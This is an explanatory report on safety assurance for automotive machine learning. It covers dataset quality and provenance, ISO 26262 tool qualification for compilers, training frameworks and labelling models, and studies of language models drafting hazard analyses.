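|---|---|---|
| DR1: images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera | Relevance | Uses a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
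| DR2: all signs are ones found on UK roads | Relevance | Removes images of irrelevant German signs |
| DR3: the box drawn around a sign contains all of it, even if something hides part of it | Accuracy | Trains the labellers and checks random samples |
| DR4: every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of samples | Balance | Merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and leaves out surplus speed-limit signs |
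| DR5: samples exist for every viable combination of conditions | Completeness | Adds synthetic images, because too few show heavy rain |

Some of these answers have weaknesses. Removing German signs satisfies DR2, but it does not add the British signs that Germany lacks, and DR4 calls for samples of every sign in the UK regulations. Merging the wildlife warnings also prevents the detector from telling them apart. That may be harmless if the car reacts to all of them the same way, but the developer would have to say so.

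DR5 is the hardest to meet. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which gives 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3). One image of each combination for each of the 43 classes would take 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset contains. The word "viable" excludes some combinations, but Hawkins does not say which, and a single image of each would be weak evidence anyway.

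A separate team creates the verification data, which are the images used for the final check. The team adds extreme conditions and combinations that are difficult for human drivers, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The developer requires the network to score at least 0.90 on average precision, a measure that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The chosen network meets this requirement until the artificial haze in the images reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. This result applies to real fog only to the extent that the artificial haze resembles it.

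### The data stage of AMLAS

The four properties in the BSI example also appear in AMLAS, the method behind the SMIRK safety case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, define them as follows:

- Relevance is the extent to which the data matches the setting where the component will work. Aerial photographs of a road are irrelevant to a camera behind a windscreen.
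- Completeness is how well the data covers the ways that setting can vary, such as sunlight, cloud, street lighting and headlights on a dark rural road.
- Accuracy concerns mainly the labels. If the car must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, labellers need a rule about which point of the body to mark. One possible rule is to mark the part closest to the roadway.
- Balance is the distribution of samples. A dataset can have equal numbers of every class and still be unbalanced in another respect, such as time of day.

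Label accuracy can depend on the labelling method as well as on care. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which a model made 30% fewer errors when its labels came from specialists who had settled their disagreements, rather than from a majority vote of three specialists. In a majority vote, two labellers who glance at a dark shape and see a bin would outvote a third who correctly sees a crouching person.

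The data stage begins with the requirements and a report that justifies them. The developer then produces three datasets, one for training and tuning, one for internal tests and one for verification. The people who build the network must not know what is in the verification data, because they could otherwise adjust the network to pass on those images without making it better at handling the kind of situation the images represent.

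Finally, the developer checks all three datasets against the requirements and explains any shortfall. Hawkins and colleagues accept that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems. Their road-sign example has 16,856 combinations of 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obscuration. The developer should show which combinations are missing and why the gaps do not matter. Allowing justified gaps is realistic, but it gives developers some room to excuse gaps that would be expensive to fill.

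### Pedestrians at night

Suppose a dataset for the pedestrian detector shows 100,000 people, 2% of them at night. The labels are wrong for 5% of the people at night and 0.5% of those by day. A wrong label means the labeller missed the person or drew the box in the wrong place.

| | People | Wrong labels | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 98,000 | 490 | 99.5% |
| Night | 2,000 | 100 | 95.0% |
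| All | 100,000 | 590 | 99.41% |

The dataset would pass a requirement for 99% overall accuracy, although its labels are wrong ten times as often at night as by day. Even if half of the night labels were wrong, overall accuracy would only fall to 98.5%. A random check would probably not reveal this. A random sample of 500 people from the whole dataset would include about ten at night, and there is a 61% chance that all of those would be labelled correctly.

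A requirement that would expose the label errors could read: "In each lighting condition, fewer than 1% of pedestrians shall have a wrong label, at 95% confidence." To check it, a second team would mark every pedestrian in randomly chosen night images without seeing the original labels. The team has to sample images rather than labels, because a sample of labels would miss any pedestrian who was never labelled.

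By the 3/n rule, it would be enough to check the labelling of 300 people at night and find no errors. At the actual error rate of 5%, the team would expect to find 15 errors, and the dataset would almost certainly fail. But labels with an error rate of only 0.5% would also fail about three times in four, so a sensible team would check more people and allow a few errors. People in the same image are not fully independent samples, since a labeller who misses one person in a dark crowd may well miss the next.

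Wrong labels in the test set can also make a detector's miss rate look lower than it is. Suppose the test set shows 400 people at night and the labellers overlooked 20 of them. The detector misses 80 people, including the same 20, who were hard to see. The measured miss rate is 60 out of 380 labelled people, or 15.8%, when the true rate is 20%. The developer therefore needs to set a minimum detection rate at night as well as a limit on label errors, and has to correct the labels before measuring the detection rate.

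The 2% share might fairly reflect how often the car meets pedestrians at night, but it leaves the network with little to learn from. Hawkins recommends including enough rare cases in the development data but advises against balancing the verification data in the same way. Copying the night images ten times would raise their share without adding any new people, and it would also copy the wrong labels.

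### Data quality and data provenance

Data quality is about what a dataset contains. Data provenance is the record of where the data came from, who collected and labelled it, and how it was changed. Engineers can measure much of a dataset's quality from its files, for example by counting night images or relabelling a sample, but they usually cannot reconstruct provenance that nobody recorded.

*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020), which is not specific to cars, grades data collection and labelling separately. Data of unclear provenance gets the lowest grade for collection because nobody can check its integrity. The highest grade requires known provenance, a full inventory and guaranteed integrity. The labelling scale runs from unchecked third-party work to fully checked labels, so a dataset with fully checked labels can still get the lowest grade for collection.

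None of the automotive documents has a comparable scale. The table below compares the general requirements of Clause 11, as Hawkins lists them, with AMLAS, which is guidance, not a standard.

| Part of provenance | ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 11 | AMLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Not named; the lifecycle must include gathering the data | The developer should justify the reuse of existing data |
| Collection conditions | Not named; they matter if a dataset requirement depends on them | The developer should record differences from the intended system |
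| Labeller competence | Not named | No general rule; suggests a documented labelling process and expert checks |
| Version history | Not named; the lifecycle must include management and maintenance | Not named |
| Later changes | The lifecycle must support repeated revision of the data | The developer must log decisions about processing and added data |

An assessor could reasonably ask for all five under ISO/PAS 8800, since the developer must provide evidence of what each phase produced. But a developer could object that no general requirement mentions, for example, the labellers' qualifications. Clause 11 requires traceability between dataset requirements and AI safety requirements, which would show why the dataset needs night images but wouldn't identify who took them.

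Later changes to the data are easy to forget because they can seem harmless. Abbaspour and colleagues discuss compressing images to save storage and removing personal details to protect privacy. Blurring every face in the training images could affect a pedestrian detector, because people on the road do not have blurred faces. If the developer also blurred the test images, the test would not reveal any such effect.

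A developer whose dataset scores well but has no known origin cannot show that the training and test sets came from different drives, or rule out that one labelling team made the same mistakes in both. Errors are also harder to correct. In the night example, suppose the records show that one contractor labelled 500 of the 2,000 people and made 80 of the 100 errors. Relabelling those 500 would reduce the night error rate from 5% to 1%. Without the records, the developer would have to relabel all 2,000 to be sure of finding the same 80 errors.

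Knowing the source also lets reviewers ask better questions. Because Hawkins says the road-sign images come from Germany, a reviewer can point out that the British drive on the left, so the camera will see many signs on the other side of the road. Checking resolution and label accuracy would not have revealed this. Hawkins does not say who recorded the images or when, so the reviewer cannot judge whether the signs are out of date.

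The network in that example also depends indirectly on a second set of images, because its training starts with the weights of an autonomous truck's network that learned from them. Hawkins argues that the driving situations are similar enough, but the five dataset requirements do not cover the truck's images. A thorough record of provenance would include them, since what the truck's network learned may persist in the new one.

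A large, independent test set with a well-documented origin will reveal a detector's common weaknesses, whatever caused them, so a developer with a limited budget should document its test data first. The origin of the training data still matters for rare situations, because a test set that contains five people in wheelchairs at night provides very little evidence of how the detector handles them. The developer then has to reason from what the network was trained on, and needs the training data's provenance to do so.

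### Bought, scraped, synthetic and automatically labelled data

A company that buys data can use the contract to require the supplier's records, including the camera settings, labelling instructions and error rates. It can also relabel a sample itself. If the company asks for the records only after signing, the supplier may no longer have the information or may treat it as a trade secret.

Images scraped from the internet rarely come with any of this information. The developer may not know the camera, place or date, and people tend to upload unusual or attractive pictures rather than pictures of dull streets at night. These images can still add variety to a training set, for example by showing rare kinds of clothing, but they are a poor choice for a test set because nobody can tell which roads the result applies to.

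Established public datasets are better documented, but not completely. Abbaspour and colleagues checked the publications behind KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset for evidence of the nine properties. All three datasets had explicit evidence of traceability, but the study counted a dataset as traceable if others could reconstruct how it was used, which is a weaker condition than knowing who labelled each image. All three had only partial evidence of label accuracy, and nuScenes and Waymo had no evidence of independence.

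The origin of synthetic data can be recorded completely, and its labels are correct by construction because the simulator sets the exact position of each pedestrian. The doubt is instead whether the data is relevant to real driving. Hawkins and colleagues recommend recording the simulator's configuration, and they expect the developer to identify how the simulation differs from the real world and show that the differences do not matter for safety.

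Generative AI makes it harder to show where training data came from. In the BSI example, simple mathematical models add fog, while a generative model adds glare and rain. An engineer can inspect the formula for fog, but the glare depends on the images the generative model learned from, so the provenance of those images matters too. The developer checks random samples of the output, which would catch a sun in an obviously wrong place but might miss glare that is always slightly too weak.

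Automatic labelling is attractive because people can label only a small part of the data that modern fleets collect. Tesla, for example, had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026, according to Abbaspour and colleagues. They report that SAM 2, a model that outlines objects in images, reduces manual work by up to about a third with nearly the same accuracy. They also warn that labelling models make errors at unpredictable points, which makes human review slow. They propose an automated check that itself uses two other learned models.

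If the labelling model overlooks people in dark clothing, the detector learns to overlook them too. A test set labelled by the same model would hide these misses, and so would an automated check with a similar weakness. The developer should therefore record which model and version produced each label. People should label the test data, or at least the night images and other difficult parts of it, without seeing the model's suggestions.

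## When must a software tool be qualified, and does that cover AI tools?

A model that labels training images never runs in the car, but its mistakes can still make the car unsafe, because the car's detector learns from those labels. Compilers, simulators and test programs can also cause harm indirectly. ISO 26262 addresses such tools in Clause 11 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018), the part on supporting processes. The clause covers planning a tool's use, evaluating the tool and, where needed, qualifying it.

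Qualifying a tool means collecting evidence that it is suitable for its task. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) quotes the standard's aim, which is that the user "can rely on the correct functioning of a software tool". Bagnara is a professor at the University of Parma and chief technology officer of BUGSENG, which sells code-checking tools.

### Describing the use

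Engineers rate a tool for one particular use, so they first describe that use in a plan. According to Bagnara, the plan must contain the tool's identity and configuration, the use case, the computer environment, the highest ASIL involved and the qualification methods. Urribarri (2025), in *LLVM in the Automotive Industry*, adds the tool's known bugs and their workarounds, and how the tool should behave in abnormal conditions.

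The configuration matters because the 1999 version of the C programming language leaves 112 decisions to whoever writes the compiler, with at least two options for each. That allows more than 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³, versions of C. Changing a single compiler option can therefore make a code-checking tool analyse a different program from the one that goes into the car.

### The tool confidence level

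Engineers then consider how the tool could malfunction in that use. Tool impact (TI) is TI1 if they can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor leave one undetected. Otherwise it is TI2. Tool error detection (TD) rates their confidence that the malfunction would be prevented or detected. Together, TI and TD determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

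| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: low or unknown confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no possible impact | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: possible impact | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. TCL2 and TCL3 require it, whatever the ASIL.

Specialists describe the levels in opposite ways. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* calls TCL1 a "high level of confidence", while Bagnara calls it low confidence. Siemens seems to mean the confidence engineers already have in the result, and Bagnara the confidence they need to have in the tool itself. Both agree on which tools need qualification. Siemens also warns against advertisements for tools that have "achieved" a TCL, because the level describes how a customer uses a tool, not how good the tool is.

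The TD rating depends largely on how the tool's output is checked. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2016), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, gives the example of a program that generates C code from a model of the software. The generator is TCL3 if nobody systematically tests the code, but TCL1 if engineers fully verify it with tests, reviews and static analysis. Engineers could also reach TCL1 by using a special checking program or by comparing the code with a second generator's output.

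A company can therefore either qualify a tool or check its output. Checking is often cheaper, but the tool's rating then depends on the check. ZVEI points out that removing a redundant tool later can invalidate the argument for the rating.

### The four qualification methods

ISO 26262 offers four methods for qualifying tools at TCL2 or TCL3. The table shows how strongly the standard recommends each method (++ means highly recommended, + means recommended). The ratings come from TÜV SÜD's *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a 2013 presentation on the first edition of the standard.

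| Method | TCL2, ASIL A–C | TCL2, ASIL D | TCL3, ASIL A–B | TCL3, ASIL C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: increased confidence from use | ++ | + | ++ | + |
| 1b: evaluation of the tool's development process | ++ | + | ++ | + |
| 1c: validation of the tool | + | ++ | + | ++ |
| 1d: development in accordance with a safety standard | + | ++ | + | ++ |

Siemens reports that the 2018 edition no longer highly recommends method 1d for tools at TCL2. That leaves validation as the only highly recommended method for TCL2 tools at ASIL D.

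Confidence from use requires a record of using the tool for the same purpose, in a comparable environment and with an unchanged specification. The record must include enough data and a systematic collection of known errors. TÜV SÜD notes that this is hard to achieve because tools change often and companies use them differently. Evaluating the development process means auditing the tool's maker and repeating the audit for new versions.

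Validation tests whether the tool meets its specified requirements. Engineers also analyse any errors they find and examine how the tool reacts to abnormal conditions. Bagnara says validation must take place in the user's environment, with the exact configuration used in production. Validation takes thousands of tests for a program that checks coding rules and tens of thousands for a compiler.

According to the standard's footnote on the fourth method, no safety standard fully applies to the development of software tools. The tool's maker selects the relevant requirements from a standard such as ISO 26262 or DO-178, which covers aviation software. Siemens objects that having a compliant process does not guarantee that people followed it. It prefers validation, which it uses for the tools it sells.

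Toolmakers often advertise certificates as a way to avoid this work. Bagnara calls talk of "certified tools" a marketing hoax, because a tool can only be qualified for a specific use. TÜV SÜD issues such certificates, but only for certain versions of a tool and the uses described in its manual. For any other use, the customer has to repeat the ratings. The two disagree about how useful a certificate is, but both leave the customer to check that it covers the intended use.

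The company records its work in an evaluation report and, if the tool needs qualification, a qualification report. An independent party then reviews them.

### A compiler and a coverage tool

Most of the software in the pedestrian braking system is conventional C code, which a compiler translates into machine code. A compiler error may make the car behave differently from what the C code specifies, so the compiler's tool impact is TI2.

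Ordinary software tests can miss such a mistake, even though they run the compiled program. Bagnara illustrates this with a short function that repeats a calculation *n* times. A single test with *n* = 1 runs every line of the C code. But when the compiler optimizes for speed, it adds a second version of the loop, which handles four numbers at once and runs only if *n* is 5 or more. The test never reaches this version, so it would miss an error there. Bagnara estimates that tests with full coverage of the C code, by the demanding measure that ISO 26262 highly recommends at ASIL D, cover only 50–80% of the corresponding conditions in the machine code.

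A team that relies on such tests alone should choose TD3, which makes the compiler TCL3. For the ASIL D requirement against unwanted braking, ISO 26262 would then highly recommend validating the compiler or using one developed to a safety standard. The team could instead switch off the optimization, and in Bagnara's example the one test then covers the machine code as well. The team could also check the machine code by hand, which can remove the need for qualification but is impractical for a large program.

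A coverage tool reports which parts of a program the tests have run. It can be dangerous without changing the product. If it wrongly reports that the tests have run a branch of the code, engineers stop testing too early and may miss a fault there, so the tool is TI2. Reporting a tested branch as untested only wastes time.

The closest published example for error detection is ZVEI's static code analysis tool, which searches code for certain kinds of error without running it. ZVEI rates it TD3 if no other test looks for the same kind of error, and a coverage tool whose reports nobody checks should get the same rating. Engineers could lower that rating by adding branches that no test can reach and confirming on every run that the tool reports them as untested. They could also run a second coverage tool and compare the results.

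The ratings of a compiler and a coverage tool can become circular. Engineers might rate the compiler TD1 because their thorough tests would expose its errors, when their only evidence that the tests are thorough is a report from the unqualified coverage tool. Reviewers should check for this circularity, which is easy to miss when each tool has its own evaluation report.

### Tools that build learned components

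Clause 11 also applies to the tools that produce the pedestrian detector. *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, an article from a chipmaker (Guo, 2022), assesses several of them. The most important is the training framework, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, which adjusts the network's weights. An error in the framework can end up in the weights, so the framework is TI2. Guo considers it almost impossible to tell by examining a trained network whether it is correct, and therefore recommends TD3.

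Guo then suggests avoiding qualification by using many more images. A use of TensorFlow with 500 training images and 500 test images would be rated TD3 and TCL3. With many more images, errors are much more likely to show up, so the same use could be rated TD1 and TCL1.

The argument holds for some errors. Suppose a fault in the framework raises the detector's miss rate from 1% to 1.5%. With 500 pedestrians in the test set, the expected number of misses rises from 5 to 7.5, which could easily be chance. With 50,000, it rises from 500 to 750, far more than chance would explain. But the team would recognize this as a fault only if it knew to expect 1%. Otherwise it would conclude that the network misses 1.5% of pedestrians. That may do no harm if 1.5% is acceptable, because the test measured the detector that will be in the car.

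A large test set alone is weak grounds for TD1, because more images do not help if a fault in training also affects the test. For example, the framework might resize images slightly wrongly during both training and testing. The network would learn from the distorted images and score well on them, then do worse in the car, where other software resizes images correctly. Testing on the car's own hardware would expose this. Guo says that simulators alone are not enough and that engineers must eventually verify the network on the actual hardware.

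The same simulator can get a different rating depending on how engineers use it. Guo rates it TI1 if they use it only for a quick check and then repeat the verification on the hardware, and TI2 if its results replace some of the hardware tests.

The same reasoning applies to labelling tools. A program in which people draw boxes around pedestrians could save the boxes in the wrong place, which makes it TI2. Checking a few dozen images would probably reveal the fault, so TD1 is plausible if someone does that check. A learned model that draws the boxes itself is also TI2, but its errors are irregular, so a quick check would leave it at TD3. A better rating would need a sample that people label independently.

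After training, a model compiler converts the network for the chip in the car. It often stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory and time, which can change the results. The maker of one such compiler, Pulsar2, rates it TI2, TD3 and therefore TCL3 in its documentation, *Functional Safety*. The maker qualified it mainly by validation, with tests that cover all of the tool's requirements. It also cites more than two years of use in customer projects and certification by an outside body, and approves the tool for models with requirements up to ASIL D.

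Model compilers are easier to check than training frameworks because engineers can run the original and converted networks on the same images and compare the results. A carmaker that did this thoroughly might justify TD1. The maker of Pulsar2 cannot know whether its customers will make that comparison, so it has good reason to assume they won't.

Many tools in this field are open source, so no supplier is obliged to provide evidence. Guo notes that users can validate the tools themselves because the code is public, but that this takes a lot of work. Urribarri, a safety engineer at Toyota's software company Woven, describes the same problem for LLVM, an open-source project on which many compilers are built. Companies qualify their LLVM compilers privately and repeat each other's work. Urribarri proposes shared test suites and documents instead, which would also suit training frameworks.

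### What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 add

Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers confidence in AI development frameworks and in the software tools used to develop AI models. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the clause is about five pages long, with sections on frameworks, tools that support the AI safety lifecycle, and principles for training and evaluating models. According to the draft's introduction, the document tailors or extends clauses from three parts of ISO 26262, including Part 8, which contains the original tool rules.

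The section on training and evaluation addresses a problem that Clause 11 leaves out. Clause 11 covers the effects of tool malfunctions, but a training framework can work perfectly and still produce a poor detector, for example because engineers stopped the training too early. The framework would pass a test against its specification. ISO 26262 has a similar gap for vehicle systems, which ISO 21448 (SOTIF) addresses, but no equivalent of ISO 21448 exists for tools.

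UL 4600 covers tool qualification in the same chapter as off-the-shelf and legacy components. As elsewhere in the standard, the developer has to identify the tools that could affect safety and argue in the safety case that it has dealt with the risks. A company that already has evaluation and qualification reports under Clause 11 could use them as evidence. An assessor could still ask about risks those reports leave out, such as engineers misusing a framework that works correctly.

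### Tools that build AI and tools that are AI

The term "AI tool" covers both conventional software that produces a learned component, such as a training framework, and a learned tool that produces a conventional document, such as a language model that drafts a hazard analysis. This makes it easy to apply a rule to the wrong kind of tool.

| | The tool helps produce conventional code or documents | The tool helps produce a learned component |
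|---|---|---|
| Conventional tool | C compiler, coverage tool | Training framework, Pulsar2 |
| Learned tool | Language model that drafts a HARA | Model that labels training images |

Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 is mainly useful for the top right cell. ISO's published scope states that the document "does not provide specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods", which are the tools in the bottom row. A language model that drafts a HARA is outside the document for a second reason, because ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards.

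ISO 26262 still applies to learned tools despite the exclusion. Clause 11 covers software tools used to develop a system, its hardware or its software, and a language model is a software tool. A company can rate the model's impact and error detection as it would for any other tool, although the result would depend on what the model drafts and who checks it. But the company lacks guidance on how to do this for a tool that has no complete specification and whose answers may vary between attempts.

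One could argue that such a tool needs no special treatment. Bagnara quotes the railway software standard EN 50128, which says that when a tool replaces manual work, evidence for its output can come from the same process steps as for manual work. On this view, an engineer's review of a draft HARA would be enough whether a colleague or a language model wrote it. The argument is persuasive if the model makes the kinds of mistakes that reviewers are used to finding in colleagues' work, but much weaker otherwise.

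### The usage levels and technology classes

The most detailed attempt to sort these cases is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety in all industries. India adopted it unchanged as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report gives an example classification with six usage levels, which describe what the AI is used for. The examples on the right are from vehicles.

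| Level | Definition | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The AI is used in a safety-relevant system, and the system function can make automated decisions using it | A pedestrian detector that triggers braking |
| A2 | The AI is used in a safety-relevant system, but the system function cannot make automated decisions using it | A diagnostic program that reports a dirty camera |
| B1 | The AI is used only during development, and the function developed with it can make automated decisions | An AI tool that helps engineers develop automatic braking |
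| B2 | The AI is used only during development, and no automated decision-making by the function is possible | An AI tool that helps engineers develop a warning light |
| C | The AI is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly | A route planner that affects how often emergency braking has to act |
| D | The AI is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one, because it is sufficiently separated | A music recommender isolated from the driving systems |

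Three technology classes describe how well engineers can show that the AI has the properties needed for safety:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and engineers cannot satisfy the required properties with additional methods either.

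A single system can contain components in different classes. The report puts the software libraries that carry out a network's calculations in Class I if engineers have reviewed them systematically, and says the deep learning model itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

A table in the report shows what applies to each combination of level and class. Existing safety concepts are sufficient for Class I at every level, and for every class at level D. At levels A1 to C, Class II needs additional requirements. For Class III at those levels, the report states that no suitable set of properties and methods was known when it was published.

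According to ISO, the guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 is relevant where AI performs the vehicle function itself or acts as a safety mechanism. The draft introduction equates these uses with levels A1, A2 and C of this scheme. It leaves out level D, where the AI cannot affect safety, and also B1 and B2, where it can. This fits the published scope, which excludes AI-based tools.

### Where a document-drafting language model falls

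A language model that drafts safety documents and never runs in the car belongs at level B, which lists offline support tools as an example. Because the model affects the braking function indirectly, it could arguably be placed at level C, and the draft introduction would then seem to bring it within ISO/PAS 8800. Even then, the guidance would not apply, because the draft requires that engineers can assign safety requirements to the AI as a function or a safety mechanism, and a drafting tool is neither.

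Choosing between B1 and B2 is harder, but B1 is the better reading because the definitions refer to decisions by the function under development, and emergency braking acts without waiting for the driver. A company might prefer B2 because engineers review every draft and the language model decides nothing, but that argument concerns the language model's decisions, not the function's. It is less clear whether writing a document about a function counts as developing it. Writing a HARA should count, since the function's safety goals and requirements follow from it. The choice has little effect on what the report calls for, because its table has the same entries for both levels.

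The technology class matters more. A language model cannot be Class I, because it is a deep neural network and existing standards do not cover how to develop one. Class II is plausible for a narrow task, such as rewriting an approved requirement in a standard format, because engineers can state what has to stay the same and compare the two versions. Drafting a complete HARA is closer to Class III, because nobody has a full list of hazardous events to compare it with.

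Engineers could argue that they can reduce this risk by doing their own analysis and comparing the results. Such a check would clearly count under Clause 11, because the TD rating includes what happens after the tool has finished. But it may not change the technology class, which depends on the properties of the AI technology. A language model could therefore have a good tool confidence level and still be Class III.

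The Bureau of Indian Standards' text also limits levels A1 to C to AI that learns offline, during development. A language model that kept learning from its users' conversations would fall outside those levels. Replacing the model every few months, as a supplier might, raises a related problem under Clause 11, because the company rated and qualified the old version.

TR 5469 is a technical report and is not binding, so a Class III result does not forbid a carmaker from using a tool. The report also provides no methodology for AI used in inherently safe design or in information for users. A carmaker would need other guidance for a language model that proposes design changes or writes the driver's manual.

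### The planned ISO/IEC TS 22440

A new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to build on the report by setting requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page for Part 1, says that Part 1 covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI used "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions". The corresponding line of the report does not include "verify". This addition matters for language models because companies may want to use them to review safety documents as well as write them.

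Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to BSI, the series applies to all types of AI unless otherwise stated, and includes details on machine learning and on how security threats can affect safety. It is not specific to cars, and engineers are meant to use it with their industry's functional safety standard, which for carmakers is ISO 26262. If neither document covers how the usage levels relate to tool confidence levels, a carmaker would have to work that out.

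ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* entered the work programme on 6 May 2024. Part 3 of the same series was still a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026.

ISO is revising Clause 11 at the same time. On 14 October 2026, national standards bodies began a twelve-week vote on the draft third edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*. The draft's scope still includes confidence in the use of software tools and does not mention AI.

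## How well do language models draft hazard analyses and safety arguments?

A company that lets a language model draft a HARA needs to know how often the drafts are wrong and whether its engineers would notice. Early researchers mostly examined whether models could do this at all. In 2024, for example, Ali Nouri and colleagues applied language models to hazard analysis and safety requirements for automated driving.

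Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Sixteen concern HARA and 14 concern assurance cases, a broader term that includes safety cases. The papers report that models can quickly suggest useful hazards but also miss rare ones, produce duplicate or generic entries and propose weak countermeasures. Many tests used small examples or public ones that the models may have seen during training.

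*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites studies of older models. In one, 64% of the answers contained useful information. In another, about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT listed needed correction by an expert. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested four models and found that only 19–37% of their scenarios were valid.

### Describing hazards in industrial cases

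Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on their SAFARI cases of unintended drive force, where the car accelerates without the driver asking it to. They reserved 1,000 of the 3,000 cases for the test. For each case, they gave the model the malfunction, the driving situation and three solved examples from other cases. They tested every model both with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before answering.

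The first task was to describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the persons at risk. Another language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the experts' texts. On a sample of 180 answers, its scores correlated strongly with those of certified safety engineers.

The models were good at identifying the people at risk, scoring above 0.93 in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and method. This part is easy because the scenario already lists the other road users. The best score for relating the event to the driving situation was only 0.200. Models often left out a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility, all of which affect how well a driver can react.

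Some of these omissions may have occurred because the models lacked the necessary information. In one published example, the experts wrote that the car accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. The model had been given the distance and left it out, but the published scenario does not mention a slope. If the experts' texts often contain details that the models never received, no model could score well.

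### Rating the risk

The second task was to rate exposure, severity and controllability. Wu and colleagues then derived the ASIL from the standard's table, so a wrong ASIL always came from a wrong rating.

They measured the results mainly with a score called macro-F1. For a single level, such as ASIL B, the F1 score combines precision (the share of the model's B ratings that are correct) with recall (the share of true B events that the model rates B):

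F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each level, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. Suppose experts rated 60 of 100 events QM, 20 ASIL A, 15 ASIL B and 5 ASIL C, and a tool marked every event QM. The tool would be right 60% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.75 for QM and zero for the other levels, giving a macro-F1 of 0.19.

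Wu and colleagues also wrote a small program with fixed rules for comparison. It rates severity S3 if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise bases the rating on the difference in speed. It rates controllability C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is closer than the safe distance, and C0 otherwise. Exposure starts at E4 on urban roads and motorways and E3 in car parks, and drops by one level in bad weather or poor visibility.

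| Rating | Best model's macro-F1 | Fixed rules' macro-F1 | Model set-ups that the rules beat, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 |

The best models beat the rules on every rating, but most set-ups did worse than a few lines of code on severity and controllability.

The most dangerous error is to mark an event QM when it needs an ASIL, because the event then gets no safety goal. Across the nine models, this error occurred in 14.9% of the events that experts had rated ASIL A to C, and in 41.0% when the models wrote out their reasoning first. For ASIL C, the highest level in the data, the rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

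Accuracy alone can hide this problem. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 44.6%, but its macro-F1 fell from 0.259 to 0.202. This is probably because QM is the most common rating in the data, so a model that chooses QM more often gets more cases right while missing more of the dangerous ones.

Written reasoning did reduce the average error in the fault tolerant time interval for eight of the nine models. Models also made mistakes in the cautious direction. In the junction case that experts rated ASIL B, one model chose C3 instead of C1 and arrived at ASIL D, an error that wastes money but does not remove a safety goal.

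### How far the SAFARI results apply

SAFARI covers one malfunction, so its results may not apply to unwanted braking or a missed pedestrian. The experts may also have followed company conventions that the models could only infer from three examples. The fixed rules that Wu and colleagues based on a reasonable reading of ISO 26262 matched the experts' exposure ratings very poorly, which supports this suspicion.

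The reviewing engineers agreed about 90% of the time, while GPT-5.5, the model with the best macro-F1, was 41.5% accurate, so disagreement between experts can't explain most of the gap. But those engineers had calibrated their judgments together, so a fairer test would give engineers from another company the same scenarios and the same three examples.

Models released since then may do better. SAFARI is good evidence against letting the tested models assign ratings without review, but weaker evidence about how well a current model could assign them using a company's full rating guide.

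### A hazard analysis of the drafting tool

Better instructions and a stricter program around the model might prevent some of these errors. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built such a tool for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe control of a system as well as broken parts. Engineers ask whether each control action, such as "apply full braking", could be dangerous if it is missing, happens when it should not, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough.

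In Tetteh and colleagues' tool, an ordinary program creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and question. The language model must fill each slot or explain why the question does not apply, so it can't skip a question. However, the model also proposes the list of controllers, and the program creates no slots for a controller missing from that list.

The researchers ran the tool with five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. No safety engineers scored these analyses, so it is unclear whether the longer lists contain more real hazards or just more text.

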